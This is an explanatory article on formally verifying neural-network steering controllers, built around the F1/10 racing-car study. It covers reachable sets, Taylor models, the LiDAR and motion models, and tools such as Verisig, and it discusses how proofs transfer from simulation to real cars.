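# Formal verification of neural-network controllers for autonomous vehicles, and how far verified safety transfers from simulation to real cars

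## What does it mean to prove that a neural network drives safely?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for programs and digital hardware, and in the late 2010s they began to apply it to vehicles and other machines controlled by neural networks. For a vehicle, the requirement is usually that it must not hit anything. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, carried out such a proof for a model of the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, and then drove the real car through a hallway of the same dimensions. The experiment tested how well a proof about the model applies to the real car.

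A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. It passes its input numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights, adds an offset and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A neural-network controller takes in sensor readings and outputs commands. On the F1/10 car, the readings come from a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays in many directions and measures the distance to the first obstacle along each. The only command is the steering angle.

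The network learns to steer through reinforcement learning. It drives in a simulator, a program scores every step with a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. In the racing-car study, the reward was a few points for each step without a crash and a large penalty for hitting a wall. After training, the weights stay fixed. The resulting steering rule consists of several thousand numbers, and no engineer can check it by reading them.

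Ten times a second, the network takes in a sensor reading and steers the car, and the car's movement changes the next reading. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. If the car turns slightly late, it ends up in a slightly different place, where the LiDAR returns different distances and the network gives a different command. A small difference at the start of a run can therefore grow into a large one.

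### Testing some runs, proving all of them

Engineers usually gain confidence in a controller by running it many times. Each run covers one starting position, which leaves infinitely many positions untested between those they try. For most machines, engineers can assume that nearby starting positions lead to similar runs, but this assumption is risky for neural networks because a slight change in the input can produce a drastically different output.

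ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much testing can miss. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier assessments had simulated 1.5 million encounters between two aircraft, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged insufficient to prove that faulty behaviour is absent. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. A batch produced an average of 17.07 near-collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, so a single batch would most likely have found no near-collisions of the second kind.

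The random runs also missed near-collisions at higher speeds. In 150 million level-flight simulations, no near-collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452.3 feet per second. Bak and Tran's systematic search, which worked backwards from the collisions, found one at 881.6 feet per second.

Verification replaces single runs with sets of runs. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, describes this as a change in the order of exploration. A tester follows one run to its end and then begins another, whereas a verifier computes, at each time step, all the states the system could reach from any of the previous step's states. This takes far more computation than one simulation, but it has the effect of running every simulation at once.

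### Checking the network alone and checking the whole loop

Researchers use "verification" to mean two different things, and *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines both. Open-loop verification means proving that if the input y to the network h satisfies one condition, then its output u = h(y) satisfies another. Closed-loop verification means proving that if the whole system starts in a given set of states, then every state x(t) it reaches afterwards is safe.

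A typical open-loop property for the aircraft networks is that, when an intruder is directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict", the advisory that calls for no manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues proved two properties of this kind for all 42 networks they tested. These proofs establish what the networks output, but not whether the aircraft collide.

Bak and Tran tested the prototype's networks in closed loop and made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory, ideal turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their search found near-collisions (less than 500 feet of separation), usually within a minute. In one, the system sensibly commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft flies too slowly for the turn to help. In another, which is harder to excuse, the aircraft is already moving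 clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in.

In such cases, each individual output may look correct. An open-loop property constrains one response to one input, but a collision depends on how the vehicle moves under a long sequence of responses. The same is true of cars. Even if a network is proven to always steer right when the wall on the left is near, the car could still hit that wall because it was going too fast for the steering to take effect, or because the network steered left again half a second later. Proving a car safe therefore requires equations for the car's motion as well as for the network.

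### Following a set of starts

Closed-loop verification relies on the reachable set, meaning all the states the modelled system could be in at a given time, from any allowed start. If no reachable set up to the time limit contains a crash, the model is safe for that long. Computing these sets exactly is generally infeasible for a network joined to realistic vehicle equations, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger than it. If the over-approximation contains no crash, the true set doesn't either.

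A one-dimensional example shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. Once a second it measures its distance x in metres and sets its speed to x/2 metres per second. This simple rule stands in for the network. A second later the car's distance is x − x/2. The car starts between 4 and 6 metres from the wall and must stay at least 0.3 metres away for three seconds.

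The distance halves every second, so the true reachable sets are easy to write down. A verifier that uses plain interval arithmetic evaluates the formula x − x/2 piece by piece. Here x lies between 4 and 6, so x/2 lies between 2 and 3. Interval subtraction allows for the worst combinations, so it puts the new distance between 4 − 3 = 1 and 6 − 2 = 4, although the true range is 2 to 3. The verifier then repeats the calculation with the interval from 1 to 4.

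| Time | True distances (m) | Computed from all starts, 4 to 6 m | Computed from starts of 4 to 4.1 m only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 4.1 |
| 1 s | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1.95 to 2.1 |
| 2 s | 1 to 1.5 | −1 to 3.5 | 0.9 to 1.125 |
| 3 s | 0.5 to 0.75 | −2.75 to 4 | 0.338 to 0.675 |

By the second step, the computed set extends past the wall, although no actual run comes within a metre of it. The error arises because the interval calculation ignores that distance and speed depend on the same x, so it includes a car that is 4 metres away but driving at the speed meant for 6. The next step then starts from this oversized set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same problem in the fast mode of a current verifier, which stores each set as a box and discards the correlations between variables and between time steps.

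One usual remedy is to keep track of how the next state depends on x, by bounding it with a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with straight-line bounds on the network and motion together. Other tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached. The other usual remedy is to cut the set of starts into pieces and verify each separately. The last column of the table shows a piece 10 centimetres wide, which stays beyond 0.3 metres for all three seconds. The other nineteen pieces begin farther from the wall and also pass, so together the pieces prove the car safe. In the racing-car study, Ivanov and colleagues divided a 20-centimetre range of starts into pieces of half a centimetre or less for the same reason.

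### Why "not verified" does not mean "unsafe"

The car in the table's third column was safe, even though the attempt to verify it failed. When a verifier fails to prove safety, its computed set normally touches the unsafe region, but this doesn't show whether any real run does. Proving that a controller is unsafe requires an actual run that ends in a crash. Tools therefore return one of three answers, which Li and colleagues label "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

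Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, point out that an unknown result can have either of two causes. The computed set may be too loose, as it was above, or the set of starts may include both safe and unsafe ones. If the toy car's time limit is extended to four seconds, a start at 4 metres ends 0.25 metres from the wall, which breaks the requirement, while a start at 6 metres ends 0.375 metres from it, which does not. No method, however precise, can prove that whole set safe; it can only separate the safe starts from the unsafe ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, a better choice of where to split the set of starts reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%, with the same controller and a fixed amount of computation.

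Verifiers still often return "unknown". Akinwande and colleagues ran their 2026 verifier on twelve standard closed-loop benchmark problems. The requirement holds in eight of these, and the tool certified six. No other tool in the comparison certified the remaining two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. A failure to verify a racing-car controller is therefore some evidence that the controller reacts sharply to small changes, because sharp reactions make the sets grow, but it is weak evidence about whether the car would crash.

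### The condition attached to every proof

A completed proof is stronger than any number of tests, and it is also conditional. Every closed-loop result has this form:

If the dynamics model gives the car's true motion and the observation model gives the sensor's true readings, the car will not crash within the time limit from any starting state in the set.

For the F1/10 car, the starting positions were a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway, the time limit was seven seconds, and a "crash" meant coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. The proof does not cover a car that starts outside that range, or anything that happens after seven seconds. A smaller condition is that the verifier itself makes no mistakes. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors kept their tool from guaranteeing its results, and left the fix to future work.

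The proof's main conditions are that its two models are accurate. Suppose the toy car is 3 metres from the wall at the end of the first second, and its laser strikes a shiny panel. The ray bounces off, and the sensor returns its maximum range, say 10 metres. The rule then sets a speed of 5 metres per second, and the car hits the wall. The proof contains no error, but it applies only to a car whose sensor always measures the true distance.

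The sim2real gap, short for "simulation to reality", is the difference between how a system behaves in its model and how it behaves in reality. A safety proof assumes that the model matches reality, and the gap means that this assumption fails. Ivanov and colleagues trace the gap on the racing car to imperfect models of both motion and perception. They regard perception as the major uncertainty because nobody knows how reflective each surface is. The problem is even clearer with cameras, since no equation turns a car's position into an image. Geng and colleagues train a second network to generate the images, and they verify the control loop with that network in place of the camera.

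A failure found in an idealised model is more likely to carry over to the real world than a proof of safety is. Bak and Tran found near-collisions even with perfect sensors and ideal turns, and few engineers would expect noise and delay to make the design safe. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been only a first step, because it would not have covered noise or delay.

### Worst-case proofs and proofs with a probability

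A verifier can assume that every sensor reading is within, say, 10 centimetres of the truth, rather than exact, and compute reachable sets that cover all errors up to that size. The result is still a worst-case proof, covering every starting state considered and every permitted error. But someone has to supply the error bound, and one large enough to include a reflected ray would be metres wide, which would make the reachable sets useless.

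The alternative is to accept a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, contrast exhaustive verification, which checks all possible behaviours, with statistical verification, which checks a fraction 1 − δ of them, where the engineer chooses the failure rate δ. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They use conformal prediction to derive error bounds from recorded runs, then feed those bounds into an ordinary reachability calculation. The resulting sets contain the car for a whole run with a probability of at least, for example, 95%.

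Up to one run in twenty may then leave the computed sets. Such a run won't necessarily crash, but the proof doesn't cover it, and nobody can tell beforehand which run it will be. The 95% also depends on new runs coming from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the engineers recorded their data in a hallway with matt walls and someone then installs a glass door, the percentage no longer applies.

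## How are the car, its LiDAR and its controller written as a model?

To prove anything about the F1/10 car, a verifier needs equations that describe it. Ivanov and colleagues wrote a dynamics model, which gives the car's motion under a steering command, and an observation model, which gives the LiDAR's readings for any position and heading. The network first learned to drive in a simulator made of these two models, and the safety proof was then based on them too, so an error in either one affects both the controller and its proof.

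### The car and the track

The F1/10, also called F1TENTH and, more recently, RoboRacer, is a racing platform for universities. The car can reach 40 miles per hour and carries its own small computer. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) describes it as a leading testbed for research on autonomous driving. RoboRacer, the foundation behind the platform, says more than 90 universities use its teaching materials.

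In competition, the cars use several sensors and try to get round a track as fast as they can. The 2020 study used a much simpler task, with a square track of four hallways joined by 90-degree right turns. The throttle is constant, so the network only steers, which it does ten times a second using LiDAR alone. The hallways are 1.5 metres wide and each side of the square is 20 metres long, according to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which reused the simulated car and one of its controllers.

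### How the car moves

The dynamics model is a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The car's state consists of its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ.

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dx/dt = v cos(θ + β) | velocity in the x direction |
| dy/dt = v sin(θ + β) | velocity in the y direction |
| dv/dt = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h) | acceleration at throttle u |
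| dθ/dt = v cos β tan δ / (l_f + l_r) | rate of turning at steering angle δ |
| β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r)) | slip angle, between the car's heading and its direction of travel |

Ivanov and colleagues fitted the constants to the real car. The acceleration constant c_a = 1.633 determines how quickly the speed settles, and the motor constant c_m = 0.2 determines how much speed each unit of throttle adds. The car does not move forward if the throttle is below the hysteresis constant c_h = 4. The lengths l_f and l_r, from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, are both 0.225 metres, so the axles are 0.45 metres apart. The throttle u stays at 16.

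According to the third equation, the car stops accelerating at its top speed, v = c_m (u − c_h) = 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second, a jogging pace. From rest, it reaches 1.9 metres per second after one second and 2.3 after two. At top speed it travels 24 centimetres between steering decisions, with the front wheels at a fixed angle.

The fourth equation gives the tightest turn. The proof sets the slip angle to zero, for a reason explained below, so the radius of the car's path, which is its speed divided by its rate of turning, is (l_f + l_r) / tan δ at any speed. The network can steer by at most 15 degrees either way, so the smallest radius is 0.45 / tan 15° = 1.68 metres, which is more than the width of the hallway.

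The car therefore has to start turning before it reaches the corner. To turn at full steering from the middle of one hallway into the middle of the next, it must begin about 0.93 metres before it draws level with the inside corner, or roughly four decisions ahead. It then passes that corner at a distance of 37 centimetres, and the proof requires at least 30. Starting the same turn 9 centimetres earlier brings the car too close to the inside corner, and starting more than 45 centimetres later brings it too close to the outer wall. The car must therefore start this turn within a 54-centimetre stretch, which takes a little over two decisions to cross at top speed. A controller can lengthen that stretch by steering less sharply or by swinging out first, but the track leaves little room for a late reaction.

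### What the LiDAR reads

This car's LiDAR scans 135 degrees to either side of the heading with 1,081 rays, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. The controllers use only 21, 41 or 61 of them. Because of hardware problems with the sensor, Ivanov and colleagues also used only rays within 115 degrees of the heading, so a 21-ray controller receives one distance every 11.5 degrees. They capped the range at 5 metres because their unit was unreliable beyond that, so a ray that meets nothing within 5 metres returns 5.

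Since the hallway has straight walls, trigonometry gives every LiDAR reading. If the car's perpendicular distance from a wall is d, a ray that hits that wall gives a reading of d divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. The distance and the perpendicular differ for each wall, so the equation for a ray depends on which wall it hits.

Near a turn, up to four walls are in range: the left and right walls of the hallway the car is leaving, and the near and far walls of the one it is entering. The car's position determines its distances from these walls, which are d_l, d_r, d_b and d_t in that order. A ray's direction, φ, is the car's heading plus the ray's angle on the car. It is zero along the first hallway and positive to the left. The inside corner is in direction θ_r and the outside corner is in direction θ_l.

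| Direction of the ray | Wall it strikes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| φ ≤ θ_r | right wall of the first hallway | d_r / cos(90° + φ) |
| θ_r < φ ≤ −90° | near wall of the second hallway | d_b / cos(180° + φ) |
| −90° < φ ≤ θ_l | far wall of the second hallway | d_t / cos φ |
| φ > θ_l | left wall of the first hallway | d_l / cos(90° − φ) |

Elsewhere on the track, fewer walls are in range and some of the cases drop out.

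A LiDAR reading can jump when the ray switches from one wall to another. When the car is in the middle of the first hallway, 2 metres short of the inside corner, a ray about 21 degrees to the right just catches the corner and measures 2.14 metres. If the car turns very slightly to the right, the ray strikes the right wall just short of the corner and the reading barely changes, but if it turns very slightly to the left, the ray misses the corner and reaches the far wall, at 3.74 metres. If the heading is known only to within a degree, such a ray could strike either wall, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

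A hybrid system is a model that switches between sets of equations. The car's motion involves no switching, but the LiDAR model always does, as Radoslav Ivanov explained when he offered the car as a shared benchmark for verification tools. In the forum thread *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, ttj suggested leaving the benchmark out that year because probably only Verisig, the tool Ivanov's group had built, could analyse it.

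Even when a ray can strike only one wall, its reading may be very sensitive to the car's heading. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away and the heading is uncertain by one degree either way. A ray at an angle θ from the perpendicular measures 0.75 / cos θ metres. If θ is nominally 10 degrees, the reading lies between 0.759 and 0.764 metres, a spread of about half a centimetre. If θ is nominally 80 degrees, it lies between 3.93 and 4.79 metres, a spread of 86 centimetres. The spread grows because the distance to the wall is divided by cos θ, which approaches zero as the ray becomes parallel to the wall.

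A controller needs such rays because they point down the hallway, where the next turn will appear. When a car with 21 rays drives straight down the middle, the two rays beside the central one hit the walls at 78.5 degrees from the perpendicular. An uncertainty of one degree either way in that angle gives each of those readings a range of 65 centimetres.

To check the formula, Ivanov and colleagues parked the real car at a known position and compared its scans with the predictions. More than 90% of the readings, excluding reflected rays, were within 5 centimetres of the predicted values. They attribute the larger errors mostly to mistakes in measuring the car's orientation.

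### The network that steers

Each controller is a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The network takes the LiDAR distances as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each, and outputs one number. Every neuron applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so multiplying the network's output by 15 gives a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. With 21 LiDAR rays, the smaller network has 5,633 adjustable parameters and the larger one has 19,457.

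The need for a proof influenced this design. Verisig works with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights repeatedly across the input, are easier to train on large scans, but a verifier would have to convert each convolutional layer into a much larger fully connected one.

The network receives no speed, position or heading, and it keeps no memory of earlier scans. If two situations produce the same distances, it steers the same way in both, even if the car is still accelerating in one and at top speed in the other.

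Ivanov and colleagues trained the controllers with DDPG and TD3, two reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous commands. DDPG trains two networks together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a steering command in a given situation, and the actor learns to choose commands with high estimated reward. Only the actor remains after training. TD3 adds a second critic, which makes training more stable. The researchers trained three controllers with 21 rays for each combination of algorithm and network size, twelve in all. They trained four more with TD3, using 41 or 61 rays.

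The reward for each step without a crash is

r = 10 − 0.05 δ²,

where δ is the steering angle in degrees. A crash costs 100. Driving straight earns the full 10 points, steering by 5 degrees earns 8.75, and steering by the full 15 degrees earns −1.25.

The steering penalty is meant to produce smooth controllers, which are easier to verify because sharp reactions make the computed sets grow. It does not apply in turns, where it risked trapping the training in a poor solution. This was probably because a quarter turn at full steering takes about eleven steps, which would earn roughly −14 points with the penalty and 110 without it.

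### The property to be proved

*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) defines the car's starting positions as x(0) ∈ [−0.1, 0.1], a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the first hallway. From anywhere in that range, the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The hallway is 1.5 metres wide, so the car must stay within a 0.9-metre band. The model treats the car as a single point, although its axles are 45 centimetres apart, so the car's body takes up part of the margin.

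In seven seconds, the controller makes 70 steering decisions and the car, starting from rest, drives about 15 metres. It reaches top speed, makes one right turn and gets roughly to the middle of the next hallway.

A proof for one turn does not by itself cover a full lap, even though all four corners of the square are alike. The car begins the first hallway below top speed but enters the second at 2.4 metres per second, perhaps off-centre and at a slight angle. To extend the proof to the next corner, the verifier would have to show that every state in which the car can finish the first stretch is an allowed starting state for the second, which the seven-second property does not require.

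### What the equations leave out

The proof omits the slip angle β because its formula uses the arctangent, which most verification tools for hybrid systems do not support. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the angle is small at low speed, and they saw no significant loss in the model's predictions without it. However, their formula gives a β of 7.6 degrees at full steering, which is not negligible. The simplified model still describes a possible path for the car, because the equations with β = 0 are exactly those for the midpoint of the rear axle, 22.5 centimetres behind the point that the full model tracks.

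Neither version of the equations includes skidding. A kinematic model assumes that the wheels roll in the direction they point, which Ivanov and colleagues consider reasonable below 5 metres per second. The platform's own simulator is more detailed. F1TENTH's *Advanced Information* lists settings for the car's mass, the friction between wheels and ground, and how fast the steering angle can change. In the 2020 model, the wheels can go from full left to full right instantly, and each command takes effect at the moment of the scan, with no delay for computation. At top speed, a delay of a twentieth of a second would carry the real car another 12 centimetres. That is more than the 9 centimetres by which the full-steering turn described earlier can start too soon, but well within the 45 by which it can start late.

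The LiDAR model returns exact distances. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) later used a more general form, with one random disturbance in the car's motion and another in its readings. Small random errors still don't cover reflections from metal and other shiny surfaces. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes these reflections as apparent gaps in the surroundings.

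The modelled hallway contains only walls. Adding another car or a pedestrian would require equations for its movement and more cases for every LiDAR ray that might hit it. The model also holds the throttle constant, which leaves out the other main part of racing, choosing a speed. The modelled car never brakes for a corner, and steering does not slow it down. If the controller also set the throttle, the car could have a wider range of speeds at each turn, and the verifier would have to cover all of them.

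## How does a verifier compute every state the car could reach?

A verifier must pass a set of states through the control loop seventy times, once for each steering decision in the seven-second run. Each time, the LiDAR formulas turn a set of positions and headings into a set of readings, the network turns those readings into a set of steering angles, and the equations of motion give the next set of states.

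Good tools already existed for analyzing the car's motion alone. One of them, Flow*, which Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan published in 2013, computes reachable sets for hybrid systems with nonlinear differential equations, but it could not read in a neural network. Ivanov and colleagues therefore built Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system too, so that Flow* can treat the network and the car as one model.

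### A neuron as a differential equation

A tanh neuron adds up its weighted inputs and an offset to get a number z, and then outputs tanh(z). The slope of tanh depends only on the function's own value: the derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z). To use this fact, Verisig introduces an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1, and defines

g(t) = tanh(t z).

At t = 0, g is 0, and at t = 1 it equals the neuron's output. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

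dg/dt = z (1 − tanh²(t z)) = z (1 − g²).

The right-hand side now contains only multiplication and subtraction, so a tool that solves this equation from g = 0 over one unit of time finds the neuron's output without a rule for tanh. If z is 0.5, g rises at a rate of 0.5 at first, slows slightly as it grows, and ends at 0.462, which is tanh(0.5). If z can take any value in a range, Flow* solves the equation for the whole range and returns a set of outputs. The sigmoid, a similar S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, works the same way, with dg/dt = z g (1 − g) and a starting value of 0.5.

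All the neurons in a layer run at once, so each layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system. Each neuron needs two variables, one for z, which stays constant within the mode, and one for g. When t reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The next layer's weights turn the final g values into new z values, g resets to 0, and the artificial clock restarts. The car stays still meanwhile, because no real time passes. The last layer's output then sets the steering angle, and the car moves for a tenth of a second. A controller with 64 neurons per layer adds 128 variables to the four that describe the car.

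This rewriting is exact, so any error comes from the way Flow* computes the sets. It doesn't work for networks that use ReLU, the popular activation function max(0, z), because ReLU has a kink at zero and doesn't solve a smooth equation of this kind. The computing time is moderate. When Ivanov and colleagues analysed networks without a vehicle attached, Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. A rival method based on integer programming was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

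### Keeping track of x

Flow* represents sets by Taylor models. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre line, with x between 0.4 and 0.6, and a one-neuron controller moves it back by tanh(x) metres, to an offset of x − tanh(x). Plain interval arithmetic puts tanh(x) between 0.380 and 0.537, so it computes a range from 0.4 − 0.537 = −0.137 to 0.6 − 0.380 = 0.220. The true offsets lie between 0.020 and 0.063. The computed interval is about eight times as wide as the true one, and it includes negative offsets, which would mean the car had crossed the centre line.

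A Taylor model avoids most of this by writing both terms as formulas in the same variable. Let x = 0.5 + s, where s lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Near 0.5, tanh is almost a straight line:

tanh(x) = 0.4621 + 0.7864 s + e, with e between −0.0039 and 0.

Taylor's theorem supplies the bounds on the error e. Subtracting this from x gives

x − tanh(x) = 0.0379 + 0.2136 s − e.

Most of the s in x has cancelled against the s in tanh(x).

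| Method | Computed range of x − tanh(x) |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −0.137 to 0.220 |
| Straight line plus error | 0.017 to 0.063 |
| Parabola plus error | 0.020 to 0.063 |
| True range | 0.020 to 0.063 |

The straight line already removes about 99% of the excess. A parabola leaves an error too small to show at three decimals.

In general, a Taylor model of a function f on a domain D is a pair (p, I), a polynomial and an interval, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. The interval I is called the remainder. To add two models, a tool adds their polynomials and their remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and computes the new remainder as

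B(p₁) I₂ + B(p₂) I₁ + I₁ I₂,

where B(p) is an interval that contains all the values of p on D. Division, sines and cosines have Taylor models too, so the same arithmetic covers the car's equations and the LiDAR formulas.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variables in these polynomials are usually the coordinates of the starting state. So after forty steps, the verifier still has a formula for the car's position in terms of its starting state, plus a remainder.

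### Seventy steps of error

The remainder is a plain interval, so it has the same problem as the first row of the table. Every later step carries it forward and usually enlarges it. Suppose the remainder starts at a hundredth of a millimetre and grows by 10% at each control step. After seventy steps it reaches 8 millimetres, which is harmless in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. If it grows by 15% at each step, it reaches 18 centimetres, and the proof may fail. The growth rate also tends to rise, because Taylor-model arithmetic does little better than interval arithmetic once the remainders are large.

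The number of control steps therefore matters as much as the length of the run. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that raising the control frequency shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because each extra step adds approximation error. This is the opposite of what engineers normally expect for performance, which is that a controller does better when it acts more often. The paper's example was a taxiing aircraft whose earlier proofs had assumed one steering decision per second, whereas the racing car makes ten.

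*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition between verification tools. In one problem, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making fifty decisions a second, or 500 in all. Only one tool proved that the controller met the requirement, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

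Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the approximation error. Halving a piece's width cuts the error of a straight-line approximation to about a quarter and that of a parabola to about an eighth. A narrower piece also leaves less uncertainty about which wall each LiDAR ray hits, so the verifier has fewer branches to follow.

The network's behavior can be another reason for splitting the starting range. Ivanov and colleagues first tried Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. The network pushed hard from some starting points and gently from others, and a set that contained both kinds produced large errors. They split the starting range into thirteen pieces, and Verisig proved that the car would score at least the required 90 points from twelve of them, taking about three hours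 altogether. The proof failed for the thirteenth, and a simulation from the edge of that piece scored 88, so the fault there was in the controller, not the method. They suggested training the network on more runs from that end of the range.

Splitting the initial states into pieces helps less when the controller makes discrete choices. In the second Verisig experiment, a quadrotor's network picked one of eight fixed commands at each of thirty steps. When a set of states allowed more than one command, the tool had to follow each one, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Each of the sixteen pieces took between 11 and 59 minutes. The racing car's steering is continuous, but its LiDAR readings produce branches in the same way.

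### Verisig 2.0

By the end of 2020, the group had dropped the artificial clock and approximated each neuron's tanh directly with a Taylor polynomial, as in the example above. In 2021, *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, added two techniques from earlier work on differential equations to keep the remainders small.

The first, preconditioning, tightens the boxes used in multiplication. Suppose two numbers each lie between 0 and 1 and never differ by more than 0.01. The possible pairs form a thin diagonal strip, but the smallest upright box around it is the whole unit square, which has about fifty times the area. This excess is called the wrapping effect. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes a box fit the strip closely. At every layer of the network, Verisig 2.0 finds a suitable rotation from the linear terms of the polynomials, computes the tanh functions in the rotated coordinates,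 and then substitutes the original polynomials back in.

Shrink wrapping, the other technique, is used when a remainder still grows too large. The tool replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. If the car's position lies between 2.0 and 2.2 metres, the new model is 2.1 + 0.1 r, where r is a new variable between −1 and 1. The set is now a box, and the formula no longer shows how the position depends on the starting state. But the uncertainty is back in the polynomial, where later terms can cancel it. Each replacement loses information, so Verisig 2.0 makes one only when the remainder exceeds 1% of the model's total range and is also larger than 0.000001.

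Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on seventeen combinations of system and network. It verified sixteen, while the older Verisig verified eleven. For one half-centimetre piece of the F1/10 car's starting range, the time fell from 52,021 seconds (over fourteen hours) to 3,654 (about one hour), with both tools running on a single processor core. This fourteenfold speed-up was the largest on equal hardware. The paper's best reported speed-up, 21-fold on a different problem, compares Verisig 2.0 on forty cores with the older Verisig on one.

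Running the F1/10 proof on forty cores shortened it only slightly, to 3,411 seconds. Verisig 2.0 can split a layer's neurons among cores, but not the equations for the car's motion and the LiDAR, which evidently took most of the time.

Shrink wrapping into boxes works well only when there are few variables. The car has four. In 2026, Le and colleagues extended Verisig to controllers that plan ahead by numerical optimisation, so they had to track many planned commands as well as the physical state. They wrapped the commands separately from the state, because otherwise the sets became too large to prove anything. Even with this step, their proof for a cart balancing a pole took more than five hours and covered only starting positions within a tenth of a millimetre of each other.

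### Other ways to represent a set

In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) divide verifiers by what they pass from one step to the next. Some pass only the set of possible states. These are often fast, and they are easier to build because a programmer can connect an existing tool for networks to an existing tool for motion. The others, including Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express, pass a polynomial formula that links each state to its starting point. These work better for large starting sets and long runs, but handling the polynomials takes a lot of computation.

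Researchers often describe a network's outputs with zonotopes, which are sets built from a centre and line segments, and a vehicle's motion with Taylor models. Converting between the two is a weak point. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* reports that each conversion loses information about how the variables depend on one another, and that the accumulated error "quickly renders the result useless". The paper proposes a more careful conversion. JuliaReach, a current verification tool, combines the two representations.

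NNV uses star sets, which describe a region by a centre, some directions and linear constraints on how far the region extends along them. They suit ReLU networks because a ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero. A tool can compute the exact output by splitting the set at every neuron whose input could be positive or negative, but v neurons can produce up to 2ᵛ sets (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*). Over many control steps the tool has to merge these sets, and the merged sets are often far too large. NNV was not designed for tanh and sigmoid networks, and it proved none of the problems on them in the Verisig 2.0 comparison.

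Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, as does the tool CORA. An ordinary zonotope is convex and symmetric. A polynomial zonotope allows its factors to be multiplied together, so it can be curved. For example, with one factor a between −1 and 1, the points (a, a²) form a piece of a parabola. Curved sets are useful because a network tends to turn a simple set of inputs into a curved set of outputs. CORA replaces each neuron with a quadratic function plus an error bound, and it can compute the exact result of applying a quadratic function to a polynomial zonotope.

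Bound propagation computes linear functions of the network's input that bound its output from above and below. The calculation runs on graphics processors and scales to very large networks. CROWN-Reach combines bound propagation with Flow*, which bounds the vehicle's motion, and splits the set of starting states when the bounds are too loose.

All the tools below accept nonlinear equations of motion, though NNV needs CORA's help when time is continuous.

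| Tool | How it represents sets | ReLU networks | Models that switch between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | no | yes, including the F1/10 car's LiDAR |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | yes | conditions allowed when preparing sensor data |
| NNV | star sets | yes | could not run the F1/10 model in 2021 |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | yes | needed a special program for switching controllers |
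| JuliaReach | zonotopes and Taylor models | yes | needed a special program for switching controllers |
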